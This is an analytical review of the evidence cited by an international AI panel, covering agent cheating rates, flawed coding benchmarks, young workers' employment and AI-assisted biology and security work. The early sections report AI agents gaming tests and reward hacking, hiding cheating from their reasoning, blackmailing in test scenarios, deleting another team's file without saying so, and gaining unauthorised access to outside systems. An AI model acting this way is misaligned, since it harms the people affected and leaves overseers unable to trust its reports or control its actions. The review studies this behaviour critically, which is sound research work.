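| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, but the other team would have lost its file in either case.

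A low cheating rate for one agent may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. These results give good support to the Panel's concern that testing agents one at a time misses some risks.

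### Whether training can fix the problem

More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, and the institute concluded that training methods have a large influence. Gray Swan's results suggest the same. The highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest, and one of the most capable models available has the lowest rate. Developers can evidently reduce cheating greatly, but it is harder to know whether the improvement extends to situations that the training did not cover.

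In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

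Kutasov and colleagues had more encouraging results at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Working with older Claude models, they found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. It also helped to train on stories of well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits, so a developer could easily mistake the higher scores for evidence of a safer model.

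In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results because some kinds of training carry over to new situations and others don't, and developers can't yet reliably predict which will.

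Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more often on harder versions. One explanation is that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, such training will tend to fail on the long, hard tasks that developers now want agents to do. Low rates on one kind of test can also fail to carry over to another. Two months before GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the tracker, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that its close predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

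InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This gives some support to the claim in Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

### What "no guarantee" means

A single violation is enough to refute the claim that agents always follow instructions, and the experiments recorded thousands, so the Panel's statement is correct and rather cautious. But the lack of a guarantee does not show how likely harm is. Estimating harm requires knowing how often agents face a situation in which they might violate an instruction, how often they then do so, how often a safeguard stops them, and how much damage the remaining violations cause. The experiments mostly measure how often agents violate instructions in such situations, under conditions that researchers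 chose. Nobody can derive the probability of an AI catastrophe from these rates, so published estimates come from expert judgement.

Strict proof is possible only for parts of an AI system. A programmer can sometimes prove that the software around a model will never let it delete a certain file, but nobody can prove how a frontier model will respond to every possible input.

Testing can put a limit on the failure rate, but a weaker one than people might expect. If a model has a chance p of violating an instruction in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

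p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, an agent service that handles a million tasks a day could produce 300 violations daily. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness undermines the second assumption, and more runs would not fix this.

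A more realistic form of assurance is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It can show that the agent has no access to anything dangerous, or that monitors would catch a violation in time, without having to show that the model always obeys. There is some evidence that such measures work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment removed 88% of the cheating without reducing success on the tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, but the agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of its cases. Routine monitoring could have caught them all. This might not hold for more capable models, so a safety case needs an expiry date.

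It also needs reviewers whom the developer does not control, and current practice falls well short. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed one such argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions, but readers cannot be sure that every company would be as accommodating if the conclusions were bad.

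### Artificial tests and ordinary use

Many people dismiss these experiments as contrived, which is a valid criticism of the numbers. Few email assistants will ever discover an affair, and a researcher who tries enough scenarios will eventually find one in which a model behaves badly. The 96% rate for blackmail is not a forecast, and even Gray Swan's rates come from scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat.

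The objection is weaker against the claim that violations happen at all, because they also occur without an elaborate set-up. Dreadnode's tasks came from a standard benchmark, and most of Gray Swan's scenarios resemble office work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from users who said their agents misbehaved. About 41% involved no real damage, and 3.4% involved severe harm. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them into categories, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so they can't show how often agents misbehave.

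Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The people running the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Calling this simple disobedience would be unfair, because Claude had been given false information. But the cases show that a model's behaviour cannot always be excused because "it was only a test", particularly if the model can mistake the real world for one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare, although an earlier and narrower search had missed one of the four.

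### Human responsibility

Salvaggio's complaint that the Panel leaves out the people behind AI systems also applies to this evidence. The Panel writes of models "lying and cheating" and chatbots that "have developed sycophancy", a way of writing that Salvaggio calls the "system from nowhere". Chatbots flatter users because companies trained them on human ratings and released the result, and Salvaggio argues that models lie because developers' prompts left lying available as a way to reach the goal. In Salvaggio's view, the Panel mistakes engineered behaviour for something that emerged by itself. Salvaggio recommends following the example of climate scientists, who consistently attribute global warming to human activity.

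The cheating data support much of this. If cheating rates depend more on training than on capability, then choices at Google partly explain the 62.8% rate, and "AI cheats" poorly describes a field in which one company's product cheats 80 times as often as another's. Salvaggio also points out that the Panel, in a passage on persuasion, called "design and deployment decisions" the primary drivers of harm.

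But Salvaggio's explanation of lying does not cover every case. Kouremetis's prompts told models not to cheat, and some cheated anyway. Training produced this behaviour without anyone designing it. No developer wants a customer's agent to ignore its instructions, and if Anthropic's researchers could choose how Claude behaves, they would not still be struggling with poor generalisation. The Panel needs a word for actions that a model's makers neither intended nor predicted, and "deception" is convenient even if it implies too much about a model's intentions.

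None of this excuses the companies, because a firm that cannot predict how its model will behave still decides whether to release it and what access to give it. The Panel partly recognises this by asking for liability rules that take account of who had operational control. In the full report, it could answer most of Salvaggio's objection by naming the developer and the test wherever it describes what a model did.

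## Studies of the tests used to assess AI

The claim that science lags behind AI can mean that researchers cannot measure what a model can do, that they cannot explain why it behaves as it does, or that they cannot give assurance about what it will do next.

The Panel's preliminary report, on the United Nations site, lists six difficulties with testing AI: developers control the test data, models memorise answers, many tests have become too easy, models can deceive, models may recognise a test, and agents are hard to test. The laboratory experiments described earlier covered deception and models recognising tests.

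The Panel's sources for the other four vary in quality. On agents, it cites a 2023 paper that predates almost every agent now in use. On developers' control of the data, it cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another literature survey, whose first author is Bengio. Several studies from 2026 give better evidence.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. A program then runs tests that the model cannot see, to check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each.

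Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required the fix to be written in one specific way, while others checked for features that the problem description left out. One test accepted only solutions with a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't mention.

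The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the institute's earlier estimate of the error rate as 5–10%, which is well below that. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room to measure further improvement.

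Memorised answers raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced a parameter the tests required but the problem description did not specify. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of problems or fixes. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix from only a problem's ID. The 31 problems are worth about six points, as much as the top score had gained in six months, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing.

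AI-written code that legitimately passes a benchmark's tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of real bug reports to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had a single attempt and none of the feedback that human programmers normally get.

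OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for dropping the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But the audit also exposed OpenAI's own model, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Four and a half months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Either share of faulty tasks is large enough to distort a comparison between leading models.

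Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned-up subset. This would not stop a benchmark from becoming less useful over time, but users would notice the decline sooner.

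### How many tests have become too easy

The Panel writes that models score almost perfectly on "an increasing number" of benchmarks. Its source is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, who examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. However, they did not count near-perfect scores. They measured whether the five best models were too close together to tell apart:

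R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. A test on which the top five models all scored about 30% would therefore count as highly saturated, even though the models failed most of it.

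The result depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error, which normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with √n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, their formula gives S ≈ 0.79, which is high saturation. The usual formula gives S ≈ 0.01, which means the test still separates the models well.

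Applying the usual formula to the same data left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, and probably too high by ordinary statistical standards. There is still a case for assuming extra noise, because scores also depend on how testers run a model. After Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it re-tested key models and their scores rose significantly.

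The study can't show that the number of saturated tests is increasing, because it covers a single point in time. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, and the overall trend with age was not statistically significant. The 42.9% figure is the more worrying one because, if it is roughly right, many tests stop separating the best models within two years of release.

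Larger test sets and those written by experts were less prone to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of their 60 benchmarks did this, far too few to tell whether privacy helps. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if a test really measures a skill and every leading model passes, the models have learned that skill.

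### Who sees the results

According to the Panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. The Panel says these thresholds lack standardised evaluation and external verification. METR's later work inside Anthropic is a partial exception. An outside body can require a company to show that its model falls below a threshold only where the law gives it that power.

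OpenAI says that accurate measurements matter for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Faults in benchmarks can affect these decisions, because memorised answers make a model look stronger than it is and tests that reject correct solutions make it look weaker. Overestimating a model is the bigger concern for a customer choosing a coding tool, but underestimating it is worse when applying a risk threshold, because a dangerous model could appear to be below the threshold.

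Companies disclose even less about agents than about the models underneath them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched for public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Of 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, they had to leave 135 blank. They found:

- no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents
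- no information about third-party testing for 23, and documented third-party tests for only three
- a safety document about the agent itself, and not just its underlying model, for only four.

A company may have run a test even where its entry is blank. Only four companies sent substantive comments, and others may keep their results private. But a hospital or regulator can't rely on a test it has never seen. Companies would also struggle to argue that the questions were unreasonable, since Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight points for Anthropic's Claude Code.

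### Why agents are harder to test

The Panel argues that testers should assess the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. Often no single company controls all of these. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, lets businesses build their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. These businesses cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use their agents. The combined system could fail even if each company tested its own part properly.

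An average success rate also hides much of what a user needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is

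C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Overall reliability improved only a little in 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the research tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Agents became better at judging how likely they were to have succeeded, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules.

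The way Rabanser and colleagues built the score partly explains the small improvement. An agent that fails all five times also gets a consistency score of 1, so a model that goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding will look less consistent. The overall score also reasonably leaves out safety, since an average could hide a rare disaster, but newer models improved most clearly on safety, so leaving it out makes the overall improvement look smaller. Even allowing for both points, consistency remained low in every model. Someone who can check an agent's work may tolerate that, but it is a serious problem for a business that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

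Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, the agents looked more overconfident than they were, because errors in the answer keys meant that correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong.

### Remedies and their limits

The Panel's first remedy is to replace question-and-answer tests with tasks that a model performs in a working environment. SWE-bench Verified already used such tasks, which shows that the format alone is not enough. The tasks also need to be new and the marking sound. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results.

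Broad tests of AI models are expensive to run. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that one run of HELM, a set of such tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within hours. A government could easily afford a HELM run, but it would be harder to find skilled people to write and check new tasks every few months.

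Keeping a test secret keeps its answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tests. An independent body could hold the questions for a private test and let other experts inspect them in confidence.

Testers must also decide what they are trying to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and that people with different perspectives should help define the concepts. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of misinformation. Testers can check a model's statements for accuracy, but they need to study people to learn who believes the false ones, and wider systems to learn how those statements spread. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account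 of how people interact with it.

Interpretability is the remedy meant to explain how models behave. The Panel includes reading a model's chain of thought in this category, although a model's written reasoning is different from its internal workings. It cites a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues subtitled "A new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, which shows that this opportunity is fragile.

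In the Panel's other example, researchers train a classifier, a small program that sorts cases into categories, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model is being honest. They need training examples that they already know to be honest or dishonest, and the classifier may not detect a kind of deception that was missing from those examples. Outsiders have access to the activations of open-weight models, but for proprietary models they depend on the developer.

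Monitoring after release can catch problems that testers did not anticipate. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of reported side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI has incident databases too, but the Panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing use while protecting privacy. It adds that they may be unable to see how people use a downloaded model. Monitoring works best for harms that are frequent and limited, and would be little help against a catastrophe that happens once.

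Deeper access for outside assessors would make most of the other remedies more effective. Assessors could check a company's test data, run their own tests and study a model's activations. But they may hesitate to publish bad news if they need the company's permission, and even with full access they would still have only today's methods. Access would improve measurement much more than it would help explain a model's behaviour.

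### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

The Panel says that AI lacks the rigorous independent assessment found in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries. Those industries provide assurance in quite different ways, and neither approach can be copied directly for AI.

Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could never demonstrate this, because by the same 3/n calculation that applies to AI agents, it would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Instead, the regulator requires flight-critical software to always give the same output for the same input, and engineers analyse how individual parts fail, which nobody can yet do for a frontier model. Bringing aviation's level of assurance to AI would therefore require explanations of how models behave that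 don't exist, as well as independent assessors.

Medicines are a closer comparison. Regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, based on staged trials and continued monitoring. Drug companies run many of these trials themselves, so the independence of the assessment comes largely from a regulator that can set requirements and demand the data. AI regulators could have similar powers without waiting for a breakthrough in interpretability.

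A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may replace it within months. The comparison with drug trials works better for narrow systems, and the Panel observes that AI built for a specific diagnosis already fits existing medical regulation. For general-purpose models, assessors would probably have to approve particular uses and reassess them when the model changes.

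### Is the lag growing?

The evidence from 2026 on measurement is mixed. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, while its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, lost OpenAI's support in less than five. OpenAI withdrew that support because auditors found broken tasks, not because models had mastered the test, so the shorter lifespan doesn't show that models are outgrowing tests faster. Finding the faults so quickly is an improvement in measurement.

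METR's new, longer tasks also show that testers can catch up, but doing so takes money and months of work, and developers release more models in the meantime. Much of the progress in 2026 has also been in finding flaws in existing tests, which is useful but does not supply better ones. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed by Quanta Magazine in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. His view fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well.

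It is harder to tell whether researchers' ability to explain AI systems is falling further behind, because interpretability has no widely accepted measure of progress. The Panel expects mature interpretability tools only in the "medium term", and the methods it cites date from 2023 and 2025. This supports its view that the tools are immature, but does not show how fast they are improving compared with AI capabilities.

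Rabanser and colleagues provide the closest thing to a trend in assurance. On their research tasks, newer models became more accurate, but their reliability barely changed. Although the score has quirks, this is direct evidence that the gap between what agents can do and how far people can depend on them is widening. The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so the gap could be narrower elsewhere, as it was in customer service.

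## Studies and records of AI in use

A government could not learn from even a perfect test what happens once millions of people use an AI system. Researchers have to wait for people to adopt the system and for its effects to build up, then collect and analyse the data. By then, developers have usually released a stronger system.

The Panel's preliminary report, on the United Nations site, says that US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen "roughly 15% relative employment declines", while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different outcomes under different institutions. The contrast doesn't support that conclusion, because the two studies addressed different questions and the newer version of the Danish study reports the same decline among young workers as the US one.

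### The American payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) produced the US figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations within each age group. They estimated a relative decline for young workers of 13% in the first version, which used data to July 2025, and 16% in the November version, which used data to September. The Panel's "roughly 15%" is between these two estimates.

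A revision came out in August 2026, a month after the Panel's report. For this one, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. They report the gap as a shortfall:

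1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen 11% and is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all occupations, these firms employed about 2% fewer 22- to 25-year-olds than in November 2022, and about 6% more people of all ages.

Several details suggest that AI is partly responsible. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them rather than help with them. Firms are hiring fewer young people, and there is no sign that they are dismissing more. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing jobs, or account for interest rates and remote work.

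Other details suggest a smaller effect. The most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT's release, although they have since fallen well below where they started. Education matters more. Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or by 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

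The comparison with government data is the most worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The decline at ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms, looks real. The national shortfall is probably well below 19%, and nobody has established how much of it AI caused.

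### Denmark, France and Canada

For Denmark, the Panel cites a 2025 working paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. A revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, appeared in March 2026, more than three months before the Panel's report. It uses surveys of 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, which the researchers ran with Statistics Denmark in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey, and the researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

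They then compared people who used AI chatbots at work with similar people who did not:

effect = (change in users' pay since November 2022) − (change in non-users' pay over the same period)

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in pay and hours instead of levels, they found effects close to zero and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also showed no unusual change in hiring or departures, including among young workers.

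Chatbots had changed users' work more than their pay. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for many teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have changed occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. Firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline. This removes most of the contrast the Panel drew between the two countries. Different institutions were not a very convincing explanation for that contrast, since Denmark was studied partly because hiring and firing cost about as little there as in the United States.

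If AI is reducing jobs for young people, it is odd that firms using AI show no larger decline than other firms. Something else, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt young office workers. Or firms may have held back from hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their method would miss such an effect, but they think it is small, partly because the 11 occupations have kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

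The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which closely resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), so at least part of the decline there must have another cause.

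SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Fewer young people are probably starting work in occupations exposed to AI in several rich countries, and AI is a plausible partial cause. The American, Danish, French and Canadian studies have not found widespread job losses.

Employers' announcements are a poor substitute for such studies. The Panel warns of "AI washing", or false or exaggerated claims about AI, and considers it a particular problem in the current wave of layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI. For example, a firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of automation.

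### How old the results were

All these results describe the effects of AI models older than those on sale when people read about the results. For each result, the table lists one leading model at the end of the data period and one at publication.

| Study | Data end | Model at that time | Published | Model at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, revised version | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
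| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November version | September 2025 | GPT-5 | November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, latest revision | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

The Danish records ended 18 months before the Panel published its report. At the 4.6-month doubling time in the Panel's chart, METR's time horizon grows about fifteenfold over that period. Moreover, the Danish study is about chatbots, whereas the Panel is most concerned about agents, which were barely on the market in 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard thank Claude Code, a coding agent running on Opus 4.6, for research assistance. That agent was much stronger than any tool the workers they surveyed could have used.

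The Panel added little to the delay. Its members wrote the report in about a month and a half, Ressa said in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Payroll data can shorten the wait further, and the Stanford team now plans to update its main results every month. But faster publication doesn't shorten the time firms need to change how they work. The Panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. If AI follows a similar path, a near-zero effect on pay in 2024 could still be followed by a large one. It is equally compatible with a small later effect, so the Danish result helps very little with forecasting.

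The Panel notes that evidence on AI and work comes mostly from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. A monthly dashboard of American payrolls will not cover those workers.

### Biological misuse

In its list of evidence gaps, the Panel writes that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It cites no study there and adds that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

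The best direct test so far is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is much better evidence than a model's score on written biology questions, because a person can have excellent instructions and still fail to carry them out in the laboratory.

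It is easy to read too much into "no significant difference". Suppose researchers divide 153 people into two equal groups, with about 76 in each (n), and that a share p of each group succeeds. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to 16 percentage points if half of the novices succeed, and about 7 points if only 5% do. In the second case, AI could double the success rate from 5% to 10% and a trial of this size would probably not detect it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models made laboratory work easy for beginners, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

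The trial cannot show what later models do. The models it tested were already more than half a year old when the paper came out, and much stronger ones have followed. The trial also cannot show how much AI helps people who already have some training. They may gain more, because they can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills, or less, because they need less help.

"Progressively" describes a trend, which one trial can neither confirm nor refute. Researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with newer models and compare the results with those from 2025. Each trial's results would still come months after the release of the models tested, so if the benefit is growing, those models will probably have been on sale for some time before a trial detects it.

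The employment data may be linked to the novices' results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people have written down more easily than knowledge they gain through practice. Laboratory skill comes largely from practice, which might explain why the novices gained so little. The researchers call their evidence for this distinction suggestive, and applying it to biology is more speculative still. If it does apply, practical skill is a real barrier to misuse, and improving written advice alone would lower that barrier slowly.

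### Software flaws

Evidence about AI and software security arrives much faster. A maintainer can often confirm a flaw soon after someone reports it, and public databases record each one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described their results with it in May, early enough for the Panel to include them on 1 July.

According to the Panel, models of this class found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw.

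Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, which is too low, since the increase is about 1,300% from 30 and about 2,000% from 20. The Panel also describes the figure as a rate of discovery, although it counts fixes. Some of the increase may be temporary, because a new tool can find a large stock of old flaws only once. The increase is still unusually good evidence of practical benefit, because Mozilla's own engineers had to accept and repair each bug.

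It is less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Most of the Panel's examples are about finding flaws. A flaw can survive for 27 years because it is hard to see or because few people have looked for it, and we can't tell which from its age alone. To measure the gain, researchers would have to give an older model the same code and budget, and equally skilled helpers.

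The Panel also writes that developers have restricted the release of such models to a select group of organisations. This was already out of date, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use on 9 June. According to a reporter at the Panel's launch, the US government had by then withdrawn the model and reinstated it.

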